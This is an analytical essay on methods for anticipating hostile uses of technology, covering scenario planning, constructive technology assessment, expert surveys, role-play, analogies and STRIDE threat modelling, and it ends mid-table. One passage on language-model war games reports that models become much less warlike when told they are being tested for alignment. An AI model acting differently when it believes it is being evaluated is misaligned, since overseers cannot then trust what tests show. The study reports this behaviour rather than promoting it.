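In 2013, Meissner and Wulf randomly assigned management students to do a full scenario exercise, part of one, or none. According to Phadnis and colleagues, using scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Students who used scenarios also rated their own decisions as better, which is weak evidence that they were.

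In one experiment, participants forecast product sales from past figures and decided how much to produce. Those who also received a best-case and a worst-case scenario made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions. They seemed to concentrate on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and to discount the other. Past sales are a good guide to next month's sales, so this was an unfavourable test for a method designed for long-term upheaval, but it suggests that people given two opposing scenarios may not take both seriously.

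Evidence from real companies is scarce. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found in 2001 that British water companies and IT consultancies that used scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. Phadnis and colleagues caution that the causation may run the other way, since successful firms can more easily spare managers' time for scenarios.

Chermack and colleagues followed 42 people through scenario projects that lasted about four months. Before and after the projects, participants filled in a survey about their organisation's agility, meaning roughly its ability to notice change and respond quickly. Average scores on the survey's four scales, which each ran from 0 to 6, changed by no more than 0.11 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

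This result is weak evidence against a common claim for scenarios. The survey measured what people thought of their organisations, not how fast the organisations reacted. The study had no comparison group, and participants answered the second survey at the end of the last workshop, before they'd had time to use what they had learned. Their ratings also might not rise if an organisation became more agile while its staff became more aware of its weaknesses.

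The European Environment Agency had RAND researchers review 52 works that evaluated scenarios. They found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that advocates often claim. The study by Phelps and colleagues was the only one they found that measured the effect on an organisation's performance. They found no study that thoroughly followed up organisations that had used scenarios to choose robust strategies to see how they had done.

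The review also gives reasons why a good scenario may have no effect. Managers may reject a story about a threat if they have no workable response to it. Ukraine's long hesitation over Starlink is similar. Participants may also disagree about what the stories mean. In a project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research, observers found three contradictory interpretations of the scenarios' axes, and the staff published without resolving them.

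### Did security scenarios catch what came?

Governments have used scenarios for security longer than for anything else. In 1999 the Hart-Rudman Commission, which advised the US government on national security, warned of a terrorist attack on the scale of the one that followed in September 2001. An addendum to its report examined 20 earlier scenario studies of American security and, according to the European Environment Agency's summary, found that all of them mostly extended current worries into the future.

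After the 2001 attacks, European governments, NATO and the European Commission sponsored many public studies of future threats. These studies focused less on war between states and more on terrorism, pandemics, climate change, failing infrastructure and conflicts over resources. They barely mentioned the growth of authoritarianism or a more assertive Russia that would use hybrid warfare, a mixture of military force, cyber attacks and other covert pressure. Some missed the global financial crisis. Many assumed that countries would keep growing more dependent on one another, though British defence planners warned that globalisation would cause tension.

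The studies were much more accurate about technology. Several predicted that cyberspace would become a major area of conflict. In 2009, a European security research forum listed artificial intelligence as a technology that could be misused. Other studies predicted that companies rather than defence ministries would lead most innovation, and that governments would find it harder to control sensitive technology. French and British planners also expected states to use their energy supplies to coerce others.

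These are substantial successes, but a technology company that relied on the studies might still have prepared for the wrong opponent. It would have known that someone could use its products to cause harm, but would probably have expected that person to be a terrorist or a criminal. A safeguard against a small group with little money may do nothing to stop a state that can hire hundreds of people to pose as ordinary users.

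The omission probably occurred partly because the European exercises relied almost entirely on security specialists and had trouble involving other scientists and the public. Studies for European Union bodies also dealt with military threats only within the narrow limits of their sponsors' remits, so the absence of Russia from these studies may reflect their instructions as well as a failure of imagination. Governments have also kept some scenario work secret, and that work may have been better.

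The West Point workshop's target year is 2026, so its flags can now be compared with events. Some of them appeared. The United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, and ended its net neutrality rules in 2017, and a global recession followed in 2020. Another flag was the abolition of the European Union's privacy laws, but the Union introduced stricter ones in 2018.

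Calculating a hit rate from this list would be a mistake because the participants gave no probabilities and many flags are too vague to mark right or wrong. One flag, "A benign product is hacked and used for malignant purposes", describes something that had already happened many times. Another was a hack that would make people question an election, but Johnson illustrates it with a news article from December 2016, four months after the workshop, so at least part of the text was written afterwards.

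The workshop's broader expectations look better. Its participants thought that launching attacks would require less expertise and that defenders would find it harder to infer intent from actions. Anthropic had the second problem in Mali. The detailed stories were less helpful for anticipating what states would do, because terrorists carry out the attack in two of the report's three long stories.

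Building scenarios differently might help people anticipate more surprises. The European Environment Agency cites van Notten and colleagues' comparison of 22 scenario studies, half of which included a sudden break with the past. All but one of that half relied on intuition and discussion instead of formal procedures, and none of the studies based on computer models included a surprise. Building scenarios from many separate trends, without first choosing two axes, may also leave more room for unusual combinations, though practitioners often consider it too slow. However, it is easier to include a surprise than to include the right one, and the comparison did not establish how many of the surprises came true.

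### "Scenarios are not predictions"

Advocates would reply that this is the wrong test, because scenarios are not forecasts. Johnson writes that "No single future is correct" and looks for patterns across all the futures a workshop produces. Derbyshire and colleagues value scenarios for changing how managers see the outside world, which they think matters most when success has made managers complacent. They cite an experiment by Audia and colleagues in which two groups did the same task, but one learned that its company had done well and the other that it had done badly. The group whose company had done well was less ready to change strategy when conditions changed radically.

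This defence works against some criticisms. A Brier score, for example, would be unfair to a set of four scenarios, because nobody has attached probabilities to them and at most one can come true in full. The argument works less well for the European defence studies, because scenarios meant to widen people's view of what might happen fail at that purpose if they leave out a major threat. Recall is a fair measure here, as long as it takes account of how many scenarios the team wrote.

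Some researchers also object to testing scenarios by experiment. They argue that the effect comes from the whole process, in an organisation with its own people and politics, and that a laboratory removes everything that matters. Derbyshire and colleagues accept much of this but still want more experiments. They compare scenario planning to treating a disease with several causes. Doctors may expect a drug and social support to work best together, but they still test each separately and then in combination.

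They do not expect an experiment to give identical results in every organisation, but they think a real effect should appear more often than not, and that repeated failures to find it should raise doubts. Neither their own experiment nor the one by Phadnis and colleagues found the effect that Schoemaker reported, so they already think it less likely that scenarios work through the conjunction fallacy.

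Derbyshire and colleagues would most like to see a trial that follows managers through a real scenario exercise in one company, then repeats the test in several others. A control group would be hard to arrange because managers in the same company talk to one another. Online experiments make random assignment easy, but they usually recruit strangers who work alone, so they leave out the group discussion.

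They propose measuring whether individual managers change their view of the outside world and recognise more of its uncertainty. That is a sensible start, but to find out whether scenarios improve judgement, the researchers would also have to ask participants for dated estimates before and after the exercise, and later check which were closer to what happened.

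## Can constructive technology assessment anticipate malicious users?

Companies usually do scenario planning among their own staff and advisers. Constructive technology assessment (CTA) also uses scenarios, but it brings developers together with the people who will use, regulate or live with a technology while its design can still change. This could help builders who miss hostile uses because they know too little about other people's lives and aims. But a government that plans to abuse a product has no reason to take part and reveal its plans.

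### A Dutch idea

Technology assessment dates from the late 1960s. Its practitioners advised governments on the effects of new technologies, but the public usually joined the debate late and knew much less than the developers. Some developers called technology assessment "technology harassment". In 1984 the Dutch government published a memorandum on integrating science and technology into society. Two years later it set up an assessment organisation, which made constructive technology assessment (CTA) one of its projects.

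The Dutch scholars Arie Rip and Johan Schot helped develop the theory of constructive technology assessment (CTA). They worried about a division of labour in which some companies and ministries promote new technology while others try to control its effects afterwards. In *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, they write that CTA shifts attention from assessing impacts to broadening the way people design, develop and introduce a technology.

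NanoNed, a Dutch nanotechnology programme, funded a series of CTA projects from 2004. CTA researchers first visit laboratories, conferences and planning meetings to learn who depends on whom. In one of the projects, Haico te Kulve studied food packaging and found that everyone was waiting for someone else to act first. Producers and retailers were reluctant to invest in nanotechnology because they did not know whether consumers would accept it or how governments would regulate it.

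He then wrote three scenarios about attempts to break the deadlock. In the first, universities and companies work together but develop only niche products. In the second, the prospect of strict rules drives out small companies, while large ones welcome regulation because it reduces their uncertainty. In the third, a consortium wins over consumer groups and risk researchers by offering them some influence over the technology. This procedure starts from existing relationships, unlike the two-axis method.

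The organisers next hold a workshop to discuss the scenarios. Developers tend to see society as obstacles to their project, whereas customers, regulators and campaigners compare the technology with alternatives. The organisers therefore invite both groups, and include setbacks in the scenarios that the developers might not expect. Afterwards the developers decide what, if anything, to change in their designs.

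Büscher and Kusche describe two approaches closely related to CTA. Practitioners of real-time technology assessment study research programmes and expert debates early on, and look to past innovations for warnings. Advocates of responsible research and innovation want researchers, companies, citizens and policymakers to consider public values throughout the process.

### Does it change designs or predict events?

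The NanoNed researchers ran almost twenty workshops. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had been able to look beyond their own interests. The workshops were less successful when participants had little at stake. In 2004, nanoscientists saw the social scientists as intruders, but they later welcomed them, mainly because of outside pressure over the risks of nanotechnology.

This is the organisers' own account, and it is evidence that CTA gets people to talk and reflect. They did not claim that it had led to better technology, and thought that nobody could attribute such an improvement to a few workshops. They also argued that a prediction can be useful without being correct, for example if it leads people to prevent what it describes. They are right, but this makes it hard to tell a useful false prediction from a useless one.

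Erik Fisher of Arizona State University led a related project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that brought social scientists into laboratories. A social scientist who works alongside engineers can question a choice while it is still easy to change. But funders, conferences and industry plans also shape what happens in a laboratory, so the Dutch researchers followed nanotechnology through all of these settings. Hostile state use often depends on decisions made outside the laboratory, such as who may open an account or buy a satellite terminal.

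CTA researchers have sometimes made predictions precise enough to check. From 2004, Dutch researchers used CTA to support the introduction of the 70-gene signature, a test of gene activity in breast tumours that helps doctors decide which patients need chemotherapy. *Scenario drafting to anticipate future developments in technology assessment* (Retèl, Joore and colleagues, 2012) describes a workshop at which 80 specialists voted on whether each of ten developments was likely within ten years. All of them thought it likely that some doctors would wait for the results of a large trial before using the test. Ninety per cent thought it likely that the test would enter national guidelines and reach every suitable patient, and 60 per cent thought it likely that a particular rival test would win the competition.

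These percentages are shares of votes, not probabilities. If every specialist had given a development a 60% chance, all 80 would have voted "likely" and the result would have been 100%.

Retèl and colleagues built the five developments with the most votes into a model of the test's costs and benefits. About 3% of the target patients had received the test in 2005, and the model assumed that this would rise to 50% in 2010 and 92% in 2020. In the model, the test would be good value for money from 2010 if doctors also followed the results more often and fewer tests failed. Although the paper appeared in 2012, its figures for 2010 are the workshop's estimates, not measurements. The paper is therefore a good example of how to turn scenarios into dated numbers that can be checked against outcomes, but it is weak evidence that the numbers were right. *A scenario‐drafting study to explore potential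 future implementation pathways* later used a similar method for tests that look for tumour DNA, and asked experts how likely each scenario was.

None of the ten developments in the breast cancer workshop involved anyone using patients' genetic data against them. The organisers wanted to know how quickly doctors would adopt the test, and they invited surgeons, oncologists, pathologists and radiotherapists, who were well placed to answer that question.

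Inviting a wider range of people does not guarantee that they will have any influence. Genus and Coles (2005), in *On constructive technology assessment and limitations on public participation in technology assessment*, point out that participants differ in their ability to argue a case, which may limit what non-experts contribute. For hostile uses, the people with the most relevant experience may be exiles or journalists who know how a security service works but not how the software works, so an engineer could easily win an argument with them and still be wrong about the danger.

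People outside the workshop may also reject what its participants agree on. In France, researchers and local stakeholders jointly designed field tests of genetically modified vines. Five years later, in August 2010, opponents of such crops destroyed the test fields. The protesters probably believed they were preventing harm, so this was not malicious use in the usual sense. But it shows that a good discussion among willing participants may reveal little about what determined opponents will do.

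### Users nobody can invite

In *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, Schot (2001) proposed bringing "all interested parties" into the design process early and keeping them involved. Taken literally, that phrase would include any intelligence service that hoped to exploit the product.

Büscher and Kusche argue that technology assessment as a whole has neglected malicious users. Its practitioners look for unintended consequences, but malicious users intend some of the consequences that most people do not want. A 2024 handbook of technology assessment did not cover the role of new technology in security, extremism or terrorism. Terrorism researchers study technology, but mostly its use in past attacks. As a result, neither group has systematically considered how malicious users might exploit emerging technologies.

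One framework distinguishes three kinds of intention that observers attribute to people who deal with a technology. Opportunistic innovators pursue a particular goal and tend to ignore side effects, benevolent assessors try to prevent those side effects, and malevolent users want to cause harm. Constructive technology assessment (CTA) works by helping innovators think more like assessors. It has no similar way to influence malevolent users, and a workshop that explained a product's dangers to them would give them ideas for causing harm.

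Assessors cannot observe malicious users the way CTA researchers observe nanoscientists. Büscher and Kusche write that the field has no access to the "malevolent laboratory" unless it imitates an intelligence service, which they reject as unfeasible. They also decided against inviting laypeople to their workshop, because asking the public to imagine violence raises serious ethical problems. CTA had broadened participation over several decades, but Büscher and Kusche had to limit it to experts, few of whom had direct access to extremists or detailed knowledge of new technologies.

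Their criticism of the field is largely fair, with partial exceptions. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2024) apply technology assessment to dual-use software, focusing on the design process. Biologists have also had to consider misuse. In early 2012, after an American biosecurity board had asked virologists in Rotterdam to remove details from a paper on bird flu, researchers paused such work for 60 days. But the virologists had already done the research, and CTA is meant to raise problems earlier.

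The claim that nobody can observe malicious users is less convincing for companies than for academics. Anthropic's investigators watched Chinese officials and a Malian consultant use the company's product for their work. A company can bring what it learns this way to a design workshop, but the knowledge will come too late for the first version of a product and will cover only the users whom the investigators caught.

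### A survey instead of a workshop

Büscher and Kusche work on MOTRA, a German project that monitors radicalisation. Since they could not ask extremists about their plans, they and their colleagues surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer questions anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. The researchers hoped that seeing the others' views would make participants reconsider their own.

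The team identified 64 people worldwide who were likely to know about both technology and extremism. Of these, 25 completed the first round in autumn 2020 and 17 completed the second, which ended in January 2021. Fifteen of the 17 were men, and most of the original 64 worked at universities or think tanks in English-speaking countries.

The experts rated possible uses of eight groups of technologies, including machine learning, drones, 3D printing and synthetic biology. They scored each use from 1 to 5 for its usefulness to extremists and terrorists. They also estimated when it would be available to these actors, choosing between now, within ten years, within 25 years and not in the foreseeable future. MOTRA gave priority to uses that averaged at least 4 for usefulness and that the experts, on average, expected within a decade.

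In machine learning, the experts gave high scores to translation software, social bots (automated accounts), deepfakes and digital avatars. They gave lower scores to face recognition for detecting infiltrators and to attacks designed to fool AI systems. They also gave high scores to several uses of drones, such as filming attacks, watching targets and killing specific people, but not to killing large numbers of people or spreading chemicals.

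An average can hide disagreement among experts, since answers of 5, 5, 5 and 1 have the same average as four answers of 4. One expert thought deepfakes would make propaganda more effective because casual viewers might take them for real. Another expected little change because consumers of extremist propaganda already accept videos they know are edited. These two experts disagreed only about the audience, so a better forecast would need evidence about the audience.

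The survey was better suited to ranking known dangers than to finding new ones. The researchers took the listed uses from existing literature, so somebody had already suspected that each would be useful to extremists. MOTRA acknowledges that this helps explain why the experts rated most of them useful. Some ratings also came from people who knew little about the subject. Very few experts felt able to judge synthetic biology, and those who did rated their own expertise as rather low. Their answers still implied that terrorists could already make biological weapons or would be able to very soon. MOTRA sensibly treated this result as a reason for further study.

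### The missing metaverse

In October 2021, nine months after the survey ended, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's future was the metaverse, a form of the internet experienced through virtual and augmented reality. The survey had no questions about the metaverse. Büscher and Kusche say that nothing they had read earlier suggested that virtual or augmented reality needed particular attention.

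Their experts had done slightly better. When the researchers asked an open question about other technologies, the answers included a possibility that the literature search had missed: virtual reality, as a medium for propaganda or a way to plan attacks. It is unclear whether leaving out the metaverse was a mistake, because Zuckerberg's announcement made the idea prominent without showing that extremists would use it.

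The team responded with a two-day workshop in May 2022. It invited 45 people, and 13 came: eight experts on extremism, three on the relevant technologies and two on civil security or criminology. They wrote scenarios from the viewpoint of ordinary users on the first day and extremists on the second.

The same features had different implications once participants changed viewpoint. In a scenario called "The Wild West", strong encryption and data protection give ordinary users freedom and privacy, but also let extremists build what the experts called a "theme park" of their own. Büscher and Kusche report that participants switched sides without trouble and produced eight scenarios instead of four as a result. This is evidence that the technique yields more ideas, but the study had no comparison group, and having more scenarios does not make any of them more likely.

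In any constructive technology assessment workshop, developers could first discuss how ordinary customers might use a feature, then play the role of a security service and work out how to use the same feature to find government critics. The results would still depend on how well the participants understood security services.

### Comparing the survey with later events

The experts gave no probabilities, so their forecasts can't be given a Brier score. The forecast period, "within the next decade", also runs until about the end of 2030. The expert who thought of software for analysing court cases expected extremists to have access to it within ten years. That was probably right, since general-purpose AI models can already analyse court judgments, but whether extremists use them this way is unknown.

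By June 2024, the Violence Prevention Network (2024), a German organisation, had described how Islamist groups were already using AI. This fits the experts' general expectation about machine learning but doesn't show that they ranked particular uses correctly.

Governments were not the subject of the survey, but its list of technologies can still be compared with what states went on to do.

| Experts' answers, 2020–21 | Later state use | How well they match |
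|---|---|---|
| Machine learning is useful for propaganda | AI-assisted influence campaigns that Anthropic stopped in 2026 | Right about the use, but most campaigns drew little or no authentic engagement |
| Drones are useful for watching and attacking targets | Russian drones with Starlink antennas, from autumn 2025 | Right, but armies already used drones this way |
| Satellite internet such as Starlink may become relevant | Russian troops with smuggled terminals, by 2023 | Right technology, but no description of the use |
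| AI sold as a service may become relevant | Spies and surveillance offices using Claude, 2025–26 | Right technology, but no description of the use |

The experts' mention of Starlink is impressive because it came more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but they also mentioned 5G networks, self-driving vehicles, weather modification and electromagnetic weapons. With so many suggestions, some were bound to resemble later events. The remark that satellite internet might matter was also too general for SpaceX to have designed a safeguard from it.

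The machine-learning uses that MOTRA discusses do not include writing computer code or compiling files on people, which were the main uses in Anthropic's espionage and surveillance cases. Büscher and Kusche acknowledge that language models have improved dramatically since they designed the survey, and they would like to repeat it regularly. That would help, because even good experts could hardly have rated abilities that few people expected so soon. A later edition of the MOTRA report, summarised in ITAS's *Technology monitoring*, covers AI and the metaverse together.

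### Who counts as malicious?

A European project called FESTOS had ranked technologies by their potential for abuse about a decade earlier. Its researchers surveyed experts on 33 technologies (Hauptman and Sharan, 2013, *Foresight of evolving security threats posed by emerging technologies*). The experts judged how likely each was to become a security threat in different periods, how easily someone could misuse it, how severe the threat would be and which parts of society it would affect most. The team then chose surprising possibilities and turned four of them into stories with a science fiction writer's help.

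Hauptman and Sharan suggest that earlier foresight studies might have reduced some recent cybercrime. This is plausible, but a ranking of threats cannot show it. A better test would compare the experts' judgements about periods that have now ended with the technologies criminals or terrorists misused in those periods, including any the experts had ranked low.

FESTOS covered terrorists and organised criminals, not hostile states. Büscher and Kusche attribute benevolent intentions to the police and security services, though they recognise that these services may unintentionally harm individual rights. That is a reasonable starting assumption for a German project on preventing extremism, but applying it to Lakana 360, the surveillance platform in Mali, would have meant treating the state intelligence service as a protector.

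MOTRA's work came closest to the Malian case in a separate workshop on surveillance by the authorities, whose participants included critics of such technology. In its account of the workshop, MOTRA asked whether merely using encryption might soon make a person a suspect. Lakana 360 now flags people who use encryption. The participants were less accurate about what would limit surveillance. They named the law and the human labour needed to label data for machine learning as the main constraints. Language models have since made much of that labour unnecessary, and the consultant in Mali bypassed the requirement for a court order.

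CTA organisers who want to anticipate hostile states have to treat governments as possible abusers, even though they usually invite officials as regulators or funders. An official at a workshop may want a safer product while another department of the same government plans to misuse it. The official's presence could also discourage an exile from describing what that department does. Organisers could hold a separate session without officials, in which people who have lived under surveillance review the design with the engineers.

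## Can an opponent's choices be predicted by role-play, analogy or threat modelling?

In a simulated interaction, workshop participants can stand in for an intelligence service that plans to abuse a product. Forecasters can also draw structured analogies with past cases, and software engineers can use threat modelling. Researchers have measured hit rates for simulated interaction and structured analogies by testing them on real conflicts whose outcomes they knew.

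### Eight conflicts with known endings

Most of the evidence comes from Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong of the University of Pennsylvania. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared role-play with the judgement of students and of game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts, bringing the total to eight.

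Participants read a description of up to two pages, usually with the names changed. One description presented a 1975 dispute between Syria and Iraq over the Euphrates as a quarrel between "Midistan" and "Deltaland". Midistan has built a dam, less water is reaching Deltaland, and both have moved troops to the border. Deltaland threatens to bomb the dam, and a rich neighbour calls a meeting. Participants chose one of three endings: Midistan releases more water, Deltaland bombs the dam, or Deltaland declares war. In the actual dispute, Syria released more water.

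The students who used unaided judgement read the material and picked the ending they thought most likely. The game theorists did the same by email. The role-players each received one part, such as Deltaland's foreign minister or his military adviser, and had to stay in character. In the simulations Green ran himself, they wore name badges, held private talks as well as formal meetings, and usually had up to an hour to reach a decision. They then matched their decision to one of the listed endings.

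In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), Green and Armstrong later gave the same eight conflicts to experts. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists occupy a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
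| A manufacturer wants supermarkets to sell its appliances | 33 | 15 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| A telephone company bids for a smaller one | 25 | 29 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| A steelmaker considers buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses demand a pay rise | 33 | 64 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
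| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **46** | **62** |

Game theorists did no better than students, and both barely beat chance. Simulated interaction, in which students role-play the parties, was more accurate than either group in all eight conflicts. When Green asked 77 people with an interest in the subject beforehand, they expected game theorists to do better than role-playing students, with median guesses of 50% and 40% accuracy. More experienced game theorists were not more accurate either. Those with five years' experience or more were right 29% of the time, compared with 38% for those with less.

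A forecast can miss the exact outcome and still be useful, so Green asked five people to rate each possible answer from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. Forecasts from simulated interactions averaged 6.6 and those from game theorists averaged 4.3, while picking at random would have scored 4.1.

The results improved further when Green took the most common decision from all the simulations of a conflict. It was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was correct in three. Pooling works if groups make different mistakes, because the wrong answers are then spread over several outcomes, but it can't correct a mistake that most groups share. In the artists' conflict, the most common decision was a smaller concession than the Dutch government made, and more simulations of the same kind would probably have repeated the error.

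### Acting and imagining

People who put themselves in an opponent's shoes, as strategists often advise, predicted decisions only slightly better than chance when Green and Armstrong (2009, *Role thinking*) tested the advice on nine conflicts. They asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict its decision. The undergraduates were right 33% of the time and the naval students 31%, compared with 28% by chance. Groups that acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

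Green and Armstrong attribute the difference to realism. Someone imagining a labour negotiation alone has to work out what the union will demand, how management will answer, and how the union will react. A mistake at any step affects the later ones. In a simulation, each player only has to respond to what someone has just said or done.

Roles also change how people interpret facts. In a legal experiment that Green describes, participants read identical case papers, but their estimates of a fair judgement depended on which side they were told to represent. Two people playing the opposing lawyers will probably show this bias, which a neutral reader trying to imagine both lawyers may miss.

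The steelmaker's decision, which Green adapted from a documentary about British Steel, shows how this might matter. The company's planners found new plants would have higher production costs than conventional ones, and existing capacity would nearly cover demand. The chairman wanted two plants, partly because the government had made promises to the region where they would go. Of the game theorists, 56% predicted that the company would buy none. It bought two, as did 10 of the 17 role-playing groups. Someone reading the case alone may give the planners' figures too much weight, because they don't have to present those figures in front of the chairman, as a student playing an ambitious junior planner does.

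The experiments don't prove that playing roles caused the gap in accuracy. The role-players talked in groups, while the students who used unaided judgement worked alone or in pairs, so discussion might explain part of the gap. But experts who discussed their structured analogies with others did no better than those who worked alone, which is some evidence against this. Extra time doesn't seem to explain the gap either, as game theorists who spent 40 minutes or more on a conflict were slightly less accurate than the rest. A better control would be groups that discussed each conflict for an hour without playing roles.

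It is also unclear how closely the players must resemble the people they represent. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises that they be "somewhat similar". In some of the steelmaker simulations, Green gave the chairman's part to students who considered themselves natural leaders and the financial parts to those good with numbers. These eight groups produced five correct forecasts, and the nine unmatched groups also produced five. Resemblance may matter more when the players represent a security service, because few students know what such a service rewards its officers for, while all have dealt with bosses and pay.

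### Forecasting from similar cases

People often use analogies, but they tend to stop at the first one that supports what they already think. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months, but the project took eight years. After the team made its estimate, Kahneman asked an experienced colleague how similar teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40% had given up and none had finished in less than seven years.

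Green and Armstrong turned this kind of question into a procedure:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes if feasible.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and says which outcome on the list it most resembles.
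5. The administrator applies a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

One expert compared the telephone takeover with a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank case had the highest rating, so the rule forecast the same outcome, a takeover at about the price offered. The bidder actually bought only the smaller company's mobile business, as the lowest-rated case, the facilities merger, had suggested.

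On average, structured analogies were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgement. Experts who thought of two or more cases were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who thought of only one. Experts who had two or more cases and direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, but that figure rests on 23 forecasts. In 22 instances, experts' own predictions contradicted their analogies. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, whereas applying the rule to the analogies would have been right 45% of the time.

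Luck may have slightly raised the accuracy of Green and Armstrong's rule for combining the cases. They later tried four other ways of combining them, which were right only 39% or 40% of the time. They had chosen their rule before testing it, but the lower figures may be a better guide to what another administrator would achieve. They also didn't assign the experts to methods at random, and only about 1% of the people they contacted took part.

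Predicting hostile state use by analogy depends on a good collection of cases. A team that wants to know whether a state will get around an identity check could ask former investigators about earlier checks on bank accounts or SIM cards. Their cases will leave out evasion that nobody discovered, and probably many failed attempts, so the team may misjudge the odds of evasion even if every case is accurate.

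### How far the hit rates carry over

The 105 simulated interactions cover only eight conflicts, and accuracy ranged from 29% to 90%, so a different eight could produce a noticeably different average.

The lists of endings made the task easier than it would be for a company. For six of the eight conflicts, Green and his colleagues wrote the list after the conflict had ended, so they knew it included the actual outcome. Facebook's staff would have had to write their own list in 2015. If they had left out Russians posing as American activists, role-play could have produced that answer only if the players were free to invent moves.

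The parties in these conflicts also knew about each other and usually met, whereas a builder may not know that a hostile service is interested in its product. One conflict that Green excluded from the later average is closer to this situation. In it, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a dangerous product, with no consumers present. This was the only conflict in which game theorists did better than role-players, being right 84% of the time against 76%. But unaided judges were right only 34% of the time, so role-play may still be useful when an organisation plans alone, as a security service does.

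Armstrong has promoted role-play for decades. In his commentary on Green's first study, *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), he emphasised that role-play had half the error rate of unaided judgement. A first-person article in Knowledge at Wharton about the same research describes the gains as the largest its author had seen since starting work in forecasting in 1960. Green and Armstrong made their results fairly easy to check by publishing their descriptions and the scores for each conflict. But three of the eight conflicts come from Armstrong's own earlier work, and in 2005 Green could find no comparison of this kind by anyone else. The 62% should be treated as a promising result from one group of researchers until others have repeated it on new conflicts, with lists written in advance.

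Simulated interaction seems best suited to predicting how an opponent will respond to a particular defence. Before Ukraine introduced its Starlink whitelist, for example, one team could have played the officials who register terminals, another the Russian service trying to get terminals approved, and a third the unemployed Kyiv residents it might recruit. The exercise would have been inexpensive, as Green estimates that writing a description and running ten simulations with six students each costs about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time.

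### War games with language models

AI models could run such simulations in minutes, and researchers have begun to compare them with people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played American officials in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same game. Of the 21 available actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the humans did, but the newer GPT-4 matched the humans on only ten and GPT-4o on nine.

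The models were poor at imitating disagreement. When Lamparth and colleagues had them write out the discussion within a team, the simulated players maintained a "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the result. This is a serious weakness if simulated interaction works because people with different interests oppose each other. However, these models are now much less capable than the best ones.

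Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested six more recent models on four simulations that students had played at American universities. The subjects included Greenland, Taiwan and the Middle East, and each decision had three to six options. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second round, after events had moved on, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, about what random choice would give. The models agreed with the students most about a wildfire and least about the Arctic, where the parties were rivals. The models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation and contained little of the adversarial reasoning that a builder would most want from a simulated security service.

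Small changes in the instructions can also change how a simulated opponent behaves. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to act as a national leader deciding whether to start a war. He varied the chance of success, public support, the economic cost and the expected civilian and military casualties. The models' average willingness to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added one sentence telling them that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The chance of success originally had the most influence on the answers of 17 models. Adding the sentence reduced that number to eight, and civilian casualties had the most influence on the other 12. A company that asks a model to play a ruthless government might therefore get a much gentler one if the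 model treats the exercise as a safety test.

AI models can predict one another fairly well, but that doesn't mean they would predict a government well. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated nuclear crises in which three models predicted their opponent's next move on a numbered escalation ladder. Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149, though some of the most important predictions were badly wrong. GPT-5.2 also tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression.

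None of these experiments repeats Green's, because none compares the simulated decision with one a real government made. *GPS-Bench* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier war games with models. It also cites a review of 35 studies that used language models to simulate people. Fifteen of those studies relied on plausibility alone as evidence that their simulations were valid.

Past conflicts are a poor test for models. Green's participants didn't recognise the Euphrates dispute under false names, but a model trained on accounts of it might. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research suggesting that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't reliably work, and instead uses a conflict that began after the models' training. A fair replication of Green's work would also use such a conflict, run the simulations while it was still unresolved, record the decisions,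 and wait for the outcome.

### Threat modelling with STRIDE

Role-play needs a particular opponent and decision, whereas threat modelling starts from the product, so a team can use it before it knows who might attack. Microsoft engineers devised the best-known version, STRIDE, in 1999. Its name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat, shown here for the messaging company that was considering a search by telephone number.

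| Category | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone else | An agent intercepts a login code and enters a dissident's account |
| Tampering | Changes data or software | An agent alters stored messages |
| Repudiation | Acts in a way that nobody can later prove | A bribed employee copies user records and deletes the log |
| Information disclosure | Obtains data without permission | A spy reads unencrypted backups |
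| Denial of service | Makes the system unusable | A government floods the app with traffic during a protest |
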